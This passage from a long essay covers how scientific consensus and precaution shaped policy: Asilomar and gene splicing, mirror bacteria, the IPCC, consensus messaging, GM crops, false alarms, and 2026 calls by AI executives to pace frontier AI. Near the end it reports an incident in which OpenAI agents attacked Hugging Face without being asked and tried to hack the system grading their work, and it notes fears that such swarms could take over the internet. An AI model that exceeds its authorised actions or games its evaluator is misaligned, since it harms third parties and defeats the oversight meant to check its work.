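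### How biologists agreed at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into the bacteria, but postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

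In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risk that worried them. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the gene-splicing method and were among those with the most to lose from a pause.

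About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had almost no data, and their guesses about the danger varied widely. They dealt with this by ranking experiments by estimated risk and requiring stricter containment for the riskier ones. The safest work required only the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory, while the most dangerous work they would allow required sealed laboratories with airlocks. They called for more care with DNA from warm-blooded animals than with DNA from cold-blooded ones, because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. They postponed a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

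Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the further safeguard of using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Even if a flask broke, the bacteria would probably die. Lawyers also warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill, which seems to have focused their attention. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without new rules, and Joshua Lederberg feared that any recommendations would become fixed in law. Nearly everyone else voted for the plan.

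They could do so without agreeing on how likely an accident was, which made this the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. They also reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had defended for leaded petrol, by having researchers start under strict rules and relax them as evidence of safety came in.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter in places than the Asilomar plan. They required one class of bacteria to be so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could be expected to preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to federally funded researchers but were voluntary for private companies.

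That summer Harvard's plan for a higher-security gene-splicing laboratory alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists argued on both sides at public hearings, and the city council halted the riskier work while a board of local residents studied the matter. After questioning experts for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the council made the recommendations law.

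The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. Studies had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The original risk was probably low, because researchers later did far more gene splicing under the looser rules without causing the disasters that people had feared. The absence of accidents under the strict rules is weaker evidence, since those rules could have prevented them.

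### Who chose the question

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had invited journalists, but no representatives of the wider public had a say in the outcome. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that scientists had turned a broad question about the uses of genetic engineering into a narrower one about laboratory safety that they were the natural people to answer.

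The omission of weapons from the Asilomar discussions looks particularly serious now. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use the new methods. Discussing weapons would hardly have stopped the programme, but a safety agreement among open laboratories could not protect anyone from secret weapons work.

Defenders of Asilomar reply that a few days were barely enough to agree on containment, and that the meeting would have failed if it had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings. This is a good reason to keep one meeting's agenda narrow but a weaker reason to leave out the public, since the residents of Cambridge learned the subject and reached a decision that most scientists could accept.

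### Why the biologists succeeded

Truman believed that the country that held back might lose a war, while biologists who did so risked being beaten to publication. The biologists paused most of the deferred work for about seven months and could continue other research in the meantime. York's calculations suggest that waiting would have harmed the United States less than Truman feared, but nobody had shown Truman such calculations, and waiting would have been politically damaging in any case.

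Small numbers helped the biologists but do not fully explain their agreement, because only two governments had to agree not to build a hydrogen bomb, and they failed to. More scientists than that could splice genes in 1974, but many knew one another, they published their results, and they depended on public funders who could stop funding anyone who broke the rules. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, and no higher authority could enforce an agreement between them.

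The biologists also reached agreement just before much money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in April 1976. In 1978, several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the safety rules. Genentech used synthetic genes, which faced lighter restrictions, and succeeded first. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s had mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

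### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and many of the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

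The scientists thought that such an organism was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Like the signatories of 1974, some were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

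Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict than on whether to avoid making a complete organism. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins for research but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms were still far off and that broad limits could block valuable work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted when it reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026 that the world still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

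The scientists who want restraint on mirror life have most of the advantages that Berg's group had. A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon, because it could also infect the side that released it. Few laboratories could attempt one, and companies can make mirror drugs chemically, without a living cell. But it will be harder to learn whether the fear is justified. Biologists in the 1970s could begin with weakened bacteria and relax the rules as results came in. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, but they could not observe how a whole mirror bacterium behaves without making one. Oppenheimer's committee had the same difficulty with the Super, which nobody could fully investigate without building and exploding it.

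## Climate change and genetically modified crops: when publics did not follow the experts

The biologists at Asilomar could keep their agreement without asking the public to give anything up. But cutting greenhouse gas emissions changes how almost everyone travels, heats a home or earns a living, so elected governments need voters to accept it. Over three decades, climate scientists became more certain that people were warming the planet, yet many Americans remained unconvinced. Experts said genetically modified crops were safe, and much of the public rejected that too.

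### How the climate panel makes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published scientific research and does none of its own. Its members are governments, and they start each report by agreeing on its outline, schedule and budget.

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate experts. An elected bureau chooses authors from the nominees or adds others whose work it knows. The authors should cover the range of scientific views and include newcomers to the process. Each team normally has at least two members from developing countries.

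IPCC lead authors write a first draft, in which they must identify any competing view with significant scientific support. Outside experts usually get eight weeks to comment. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, these reviewers nominate themselves and are accepted for their relevant expertise, so a qualified critic can take part. The authors then revise the draft for a second review, by governments as well as experts. At least two editors for each chapter check that the authors have considered every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies.

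At the end, government delegates discuss a short summary for policymakers with the authors and approve it line by line, by consensus. They give the much longer chapters only "acceptance", which means they consider them balanced but have not agreed to every sentence. Bommasani, who wants AI researchers to learn from this process, notes that the authors also reach agreement by reasoning with one another, not by voting.

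Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets delegates cut what they dislike. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, although the chapter itself survived. Oil exporters must approve the summary too, which makes it hard to include an exaggerated warning. On Miller's account of consensus, agreement among parties with such different interests deserves extra trust.

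IPCC authors also use fixed terms to say how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told them to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, on five levels from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Confidence differs from probability, since you can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

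Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down an estimate privately before the discussion starts, much as in the Delphi method.

The wording on human influence shows how expert agreement grew firmer:

| Report | Finding on human influence | Probability behind the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence | None given |
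| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | More than 66% |
| 2007 | They very likely did | More than 90% |
| 2013 | People were extremely likely to be the main cause | More than 95% |
| 2021 | People have unequivocally warmed the climate | Stated as fact |

Agreement on the science has not prevented a long fight over when the IPCC should publish its next three reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026, for the sixth meeting in a row, governments failed to agree on a timetable. Many want all three reports in time for a United Nations review of climate action that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some of them later. The case for a slower schedule, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), is that the bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, so finishing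 in 2028 would leave them less than three years.

In December the IPCC's member governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable for the seventh assessment report until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, said the work could go on only "under very difficult conditions". The consensus rule gives weight to what the members approve, but it also lets a few of them delay the others.

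### Counting the papers

An IPCC report is long, and people who doubt its authors are unlikely to read it. Some researchers therefore looked for a simple measure of how widely scientists agreed.

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* that she had read the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that people were changing the climate. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected the idea. The three-quarters figure depends heavily on counting implicit acceptance. It includes papers about the effects of warming or ways to limit it, and someone who studies how heat affects wheat, for example, may have no special knowledge of what causes the warming.

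John Cook and colleagues made a much larger count in 2013, of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, rated each abstract. They found that 66.4 per cent took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6 per cent endorsed human causation, 0.7 per cent rejected it and 0.3 per cent were uncertain. The famous figure of 97 per cent leaves out the first group:

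32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 97%.

Critics objected that the count left out two-thirds of the abstracts. This objection is weak because scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept. Few biology papers, for example, state that evolution happened. A better objection is that most of the remaining abstracts said or implied that people cause warming without saying how much of it, and fewer than a hundred explicitly attributed at least half of it to people. The count therefore gives less support to the stronger claim that people are the main cause, for which the IPCC reports are better evidence.

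The volunteers' sympathies may also have biased their ratings. Cook and colleagues asked the papers' authors to rate them too, and 1,200 replied. Of the papers that their authors said took a position, 97 per cent again endorsed human causation, although authors who replied may differ from those who did not. The economist Richard Tol reanalysed the volunteers' ratings, found inconsistencies and put the figure nearer 91 per cent. He said he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause.

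### How Americans divided by party

In 1997 slightly under half of Republicans and Democrats alike told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In the same period the IPCC went from finding a discernible human influence on the climate to calling human influence very likely the main cause of warming.

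Leaders' messages are a better explanation for why the parties moved apart than scientific evidence, which was available to both. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". But Republican politicians, fossil fuel companies and conservative research institutes campaigned against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set fixed emissions cuts for rich countries. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised the party to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue. Tobacco companies had earlier emphasized scientific uncertainty too, and some of the same people were involved. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a prominent critic of climate science, had previously helped R. J. Reynolds distribute research money.

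Most voters cannot check a climate model, so they rely on people they trust. In 2008, the people Republican voters trusted mostly said that the science was unsettled or that the remedy was too expensive.

### What happens when people hear about the consensus

If voters underestimate how far scientists agree, telling them might help. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as the gateway belief model. In the model, a message about the consensus raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and those beliefs increase support for action.

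They tested it on about 1,100 Americans and reported that every step worked. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data in 2017 and disagreed. He found that people who saw the message had raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but that their own beliefs and support for action did not differ significantly from those of people who had not seen it. The steps were statistically linked, but a hidden cause such as party loyalty could produce the same links, just as Fisher had proposed that a gene could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Van der Linden and colleagues later repeated the study with more than 6,000 Americans and again reported small effects through the chain of steps.

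*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is the widest test so far, with 10,527 participants. Before seeing any message, participants underestimated the 97 per cent figure by 12 percentage points on average, and by 21 in the Chinese sample. The researchers then showed some of them a message about the 97 per cent figure and the rest, the comparison group, an unrelated message. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the spread of individual answers. The last column below converts *d* into the percentage of the comparison group that would score lower than the average person shown the 97 per cent message, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this percentage would be 50.

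| Outcome | *d* | Share exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People who saw the message clearly learned what scientists think, and their own beliefs shifted slightly. There was weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action. Earlier reviews of many experiments found much the same.

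A chain of beliefs would produce numbers like these if little passed from one step to the next. Suppose that a fifth of each change carries over. The 0.47 at the first step becomes about 0.09 for belief and 0.02 for support. (The fifth is invented, and other explanations would fit the results equally well.)

A second version of the message, which added that 88 per cent of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, did no better. The researchers recruited through social media, so two-thirds of the participants had a degree and many probably accepted climate change already, which left the message less room to change their views. A single message also costs little to send, and a small shift across millions of people might matter. Still, an advocate who hopes to change policy by publicising a consensus has little evidence that this works.

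### The cultural-cognition objection

Kahan doubts that lack of information is the main problem. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can affect their standing among friends, relatives and colleagues. Kahan argues that people therefore tend to accept the evidence that fits their group's values, which he calls cultural cognition.

In an experiment that Kahan and colleagues published in 2011, Americans judged whether a fictional scientist with excellent credentials was a trustworthy expert on climate change. Some read that the scientist thought the danger was established, and others read that the same scientist thought it was unsettled. When the scientist warned of danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept the scientist as an expert. When the scientist expressed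 doubt, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to accept the scientist as an expert. Both groups might sincerely say they follow the experts while disagreeing about who the experts are.

The following year Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change, though no more worried about it on average. Higher scores went with less worry among people with individualistic values and slightly more worry among those with egalitarian values. If ignorance caused the dispute, people who knew more should have been less divided.

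*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* is evidence against versions of this theory that predict a consensus message will backfire with people whose values it offends. Participants on the political right moved their estimates somewhat more than those on the left, mainly because they had started further from the true figure. People don't lose friends by raising their estimate of how many scientists agree, but they might by supporting a carbon tax, and the message had no clear effect on that support. Kahan seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people can learn what scientists think, but more accurate about which policies they will support.

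Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, went further in a 2004 essay, arguing that more research can make such disputes worse. Nature is so complicated that different sciences can give opposing sides sound facts. In the debate about modified crops, a molecular biologist may stress how precisely a gene can be placed, while an ecologist may stress how unpredictably the plant may behave in a field. Neither is wrong, and more work in both fields gives each side stronger evidence. Politicians then argue about data when they disagree about who should pay or how much risk is fair. Sarewitz wanted them to argue openly about those values first, then use science to pursue the goals they had chosen.

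Wind power in Texas offers some support for the idea that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The state's government has rarely been keen on climate policy, but in 1999 Governor George W. Bush signed a law requiring more renewable power, and Texas now produces more wind electricity than any other state. Landowners wanted the rent and customers wanted cheap power. Sunstein would call this an incompletely theorised agreement.

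Sarewitz's argument has limits, though. Without research, nobody would have known that the climate was warming or that the ozone layer was thinning, and new measurements settled the dispute over what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research is least likely to end a dispute when the sides would want different things even if they agreed on all the facts.

### Modified crops and a sceptical public

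Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these plants carry genes that let them survive a weedkiller or make them poisonous to certain insects. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in January 2015, 88 per cent of the scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. This 51-point gap was the widest on any issue Pew asked about. The gap on whether climate change was mostly due to human activity was 37 points.

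A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine is stronger evidence that experts agree than the views of a general scientific association's members, who are not all experts on food. A committee of 20 considered more than 900 studies and heard from critics and supporters. It found no substantiated evidence that genetically modified foods were less safe than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease in North America, where people had eaten modified foods for about 20 years, with disease in Western Europe, where people ate few of them. It found no difference in the long-term pattern of cancer, obesity or several other conditions that critics had linked to the crops. The comparison was weak evidence by itself because the two populations differ in many ways, but its results agreed with the animal studies and chemical tests.

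But the committee also found that weeds had become resistant to the weedkillers, which was a serious problem for farmers, and that national data did not show that the crops had made American yields rise faster.

About 300 scientists and other academics signed a 2015 statement denying that there was a consensus on safety. They pointed out, as Miller would, that seed companies had paid for much of the research. Industry funding is a fair reason for suspicion, but it cannot explain all of the agreement. The European Union, which had no wish to favor American seed companies, had funded 130 projects on modified organisms over 25 years. In 2010 the European Commission concluded from those projects that the technology was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding.

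European governments restricted the crops anyway. They approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 and introduced compulsory labelling. A 2015 law let each EU country ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them did so. Governments could now object to the technology openly, without presenting their objection as a finding about risk. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, was still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain.

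### Why people rejected the reassurance

Some opponents of genetically modified food do misunderstand the science. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the most extreme opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. Better information might help such people if they were open to it.

But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Around 2000, a team of European researchers led by Claire Marris held discussions with ordinary people in five countries. Few participants demanded zero risk or thought that only modified tomatoes had genes, though officials tended to assume such views were common. Participants asked questions that toxicity studies in rats cannot answer: who needed the crops, who would benefit, why nobody had consulted them, and whether regulators would have the power to act if something went wrong.

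Trust was especially low in Britain. For years its government had told people that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, and in March 1996 it admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. When modified soya arrived from America a few months later, shoppers had good reason to distrust official assurances about it, even if those assurances were right.

The early modified crops also gave shoppers no visible benefit. Farmers saved labour and companies sold seed, while consumers got the same food with an unfamiliar worry. Sales of one tomato paste show that this mattered. From 1996 two British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Sales collapsed after a scientist claimed on television in 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats.

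Others objected to corporate control. Companies patented the seeds and made farmers agree not to save any, so farmers had to buy new seed each year. Someone can accept every finding of the National Academies and still oppose a food supply that depends on a few firms.

American opinion on genetically modified foods did not divide by party. In 2016 Pew found that 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought them worse for health. Party loyalty can stop people from following experts, as it did on climate change, but so can distrust of the experts' backers. Opinion on AI in the United States so far looks more like the second case.

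### Warnings that prove wrong

Restricting a safe technology can also cause harm. Researchers developed "golden rice" to supply vitamin A in countries where children go blind or die for lack of it. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because approval of the rice was delayed. Their estimate assumes the rice was ready and people would have eaten it, and critics dispute both assumptions. In 2024 a Philippine court revoked a permit to grow golden rice, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

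Histories of hazardous technologies seldom feature such cases. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* covered radiation, asbestos, CFCs and 11 other well-known hazards. In every case the early warnings had been right and governments had acted too late. A reader of such a list could easily conclude that warnings usually prove right.

The list cannot show that, because its editors chose hazards that had already proved real. Suppose that people issue 1,000 warnings about new technologies and 200 are correct. Half of the correct ones end in a famous disaster, while only 2 per cent of the mistaken ones are remembered at all. Historians then have 100 correct warnings to write about and 16 mistaken ones. About 86 per cent of the remembered warnings were right, although only 20 per cent of all warnings were. (The numbers are invented, but any difference in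 how often the two kinds are remembered will distort the list.)

The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and included a chapter on false alarms in its second volume, in 2013. In that chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts, added up from their list of cases, were these:

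| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The jury is still out | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine ones were swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, the plant disease southern corn leaf blight, and irradiated food. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and American regulators required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later found that it caused the cancer through a process that seems not to matter in humans.

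In the swine flu case, the experts agreed. In January 1976 a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Three theories of how epidemics recur all pointed to a new one. President Gerald Ford called in leading experts, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the entire country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

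The experts' unanimity hid some doubts. An adviser had earlier suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the official committee never properly discussed this. A British team had infected six volunteers with the virus and seen only mild symptoms. Hansen and Tickner concluded that officials should not suggest there is a consensus when there is none.

Although the warning turned out to be wrong, they also doubted that acting on it was foolish given what people knew at the time, and some arithmetic supports them. The government set aside $135 million, and the flu epidemic of 1957 had cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, it was worth paying for as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 4 per cent (135 / 3,500). Counting side effects would raise that threshold, and counting deaths from an epidemic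 would lower it.

Hansen and Tickner found four genuine false alarms among 88 cases and concluded that such alarms are "few and far between", but their method does not support so general a claim. Most of the 88 came from a few books by opponents of regulation, who had counted ozone depletion and global warming as false alarms. The review therefore shows that those writers were unreliable, but not how often warnings in general prove false. Measuring that would require a list of warnings compiled at the time, before anyone knew the outcomes.

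The verdicts also depend on a demanding standard of proof. Harmlessness is hard to prove, as the defenders of leaded petrol had argued, so doubtful cases are classed as "the jury is still out". Only 32 of the 88 cases were clearly settled as real risks or false alarms, and 4 of those 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the undecided cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, the share of false alarms would rise to 20 in 64, or nearly a third. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could try.

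Their definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because frightened parents refused it for their children.

Modified crops are among the undecided cases. The Nature Institute, which publishes criticism of genetic engineering, quotes the statement that "the early indications of harm are just emerging" from another part of the 2013 volume. In 2016 the National Academies found no such harm to people who ate the crops. In terms of consumer safety, modified food now looks much like irradiated food, which Hansen and Tickner counted as a false alarm after judging it only on that question. The critics' concerns about weeds and about who should control the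 seed supply remain.

Some successful warnings are hard to tell from false ones because, as with gene splicing, the precautions may have prevented any harm. Swine flu was clearly a false alarm, since the virus did not spread even among the 160 million unvaccinated Americans.

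## What happened when AI companies themselves warned of danger

Several heads of AI companies have warned that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe, whereas companies that sold cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs spent years telling the public their products were safe. By the autumn of 2026, these AI executives were asking governments for limits. The US government's main response by early December was a one-page voluntary pledge. Some critics thought the warnings were a sales pitch or a way to shut out competitors.

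### From a six-month pause to an outline for a law

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and no leading company announced a pause.

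Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. It placed no requirements on their companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were exaggerated and did not sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand, for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The signers included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. If governments accepted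 this demand, a lack of consensus would delay the companies rather than the regulators, much as Yandell Henderson had wanted for leaded petrol.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google.

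The calls became more urgent in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him.

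This was a change for Amodei. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had complained that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that current models were good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two would be well spent.

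Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That much damage would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody died.

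Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a US law based on these steps. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and it would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Another principle covers the overall pace of frontier AI development.

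The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. If a company produced a new model every four months, a three-month wait would cut the time each model could help build its successor from four months to one. The previous model could keep working during the wait, so the limit would slow progress a lot only if each model were much better at research than the one before.

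OpenAI's leaders also argued that laboratories should prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for strict limits on the same day, and that the most powerful companies were begging for someone to slow or stop them. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Between 2023 and 2026 the companies' requests became much more specific about who should check their models and for how long, but Amodei never joined the call for a ban.

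### Laws, pledges and speeches

Some binding rules for the most capable models already existed, but governments had adopted them before the companies' appeals of 2026.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, duties on makers of the most powerful models | Applied from August 2025 | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Law, with effect from 2027 |
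| FRONTIER Act, US House of Representatives | Pending in July 2026 | Bill |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| United Nations framework and Britain's "Manchester Compact" | November 2026 | Proposals |

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below those for catastrophe in the expert surveys. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI.

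By mid-September, Congress had dozens of AI bills, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought the FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. But House Republican leaders did not want to slow the companies down. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. In early December, Amodei was still asking Congress to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

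The Trump administration preferred a voluntary pledge. On 29 September the president gathered technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord recommends that companies track what their models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Leading laboratories were already doing several of these things.

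Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as though the work were done, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

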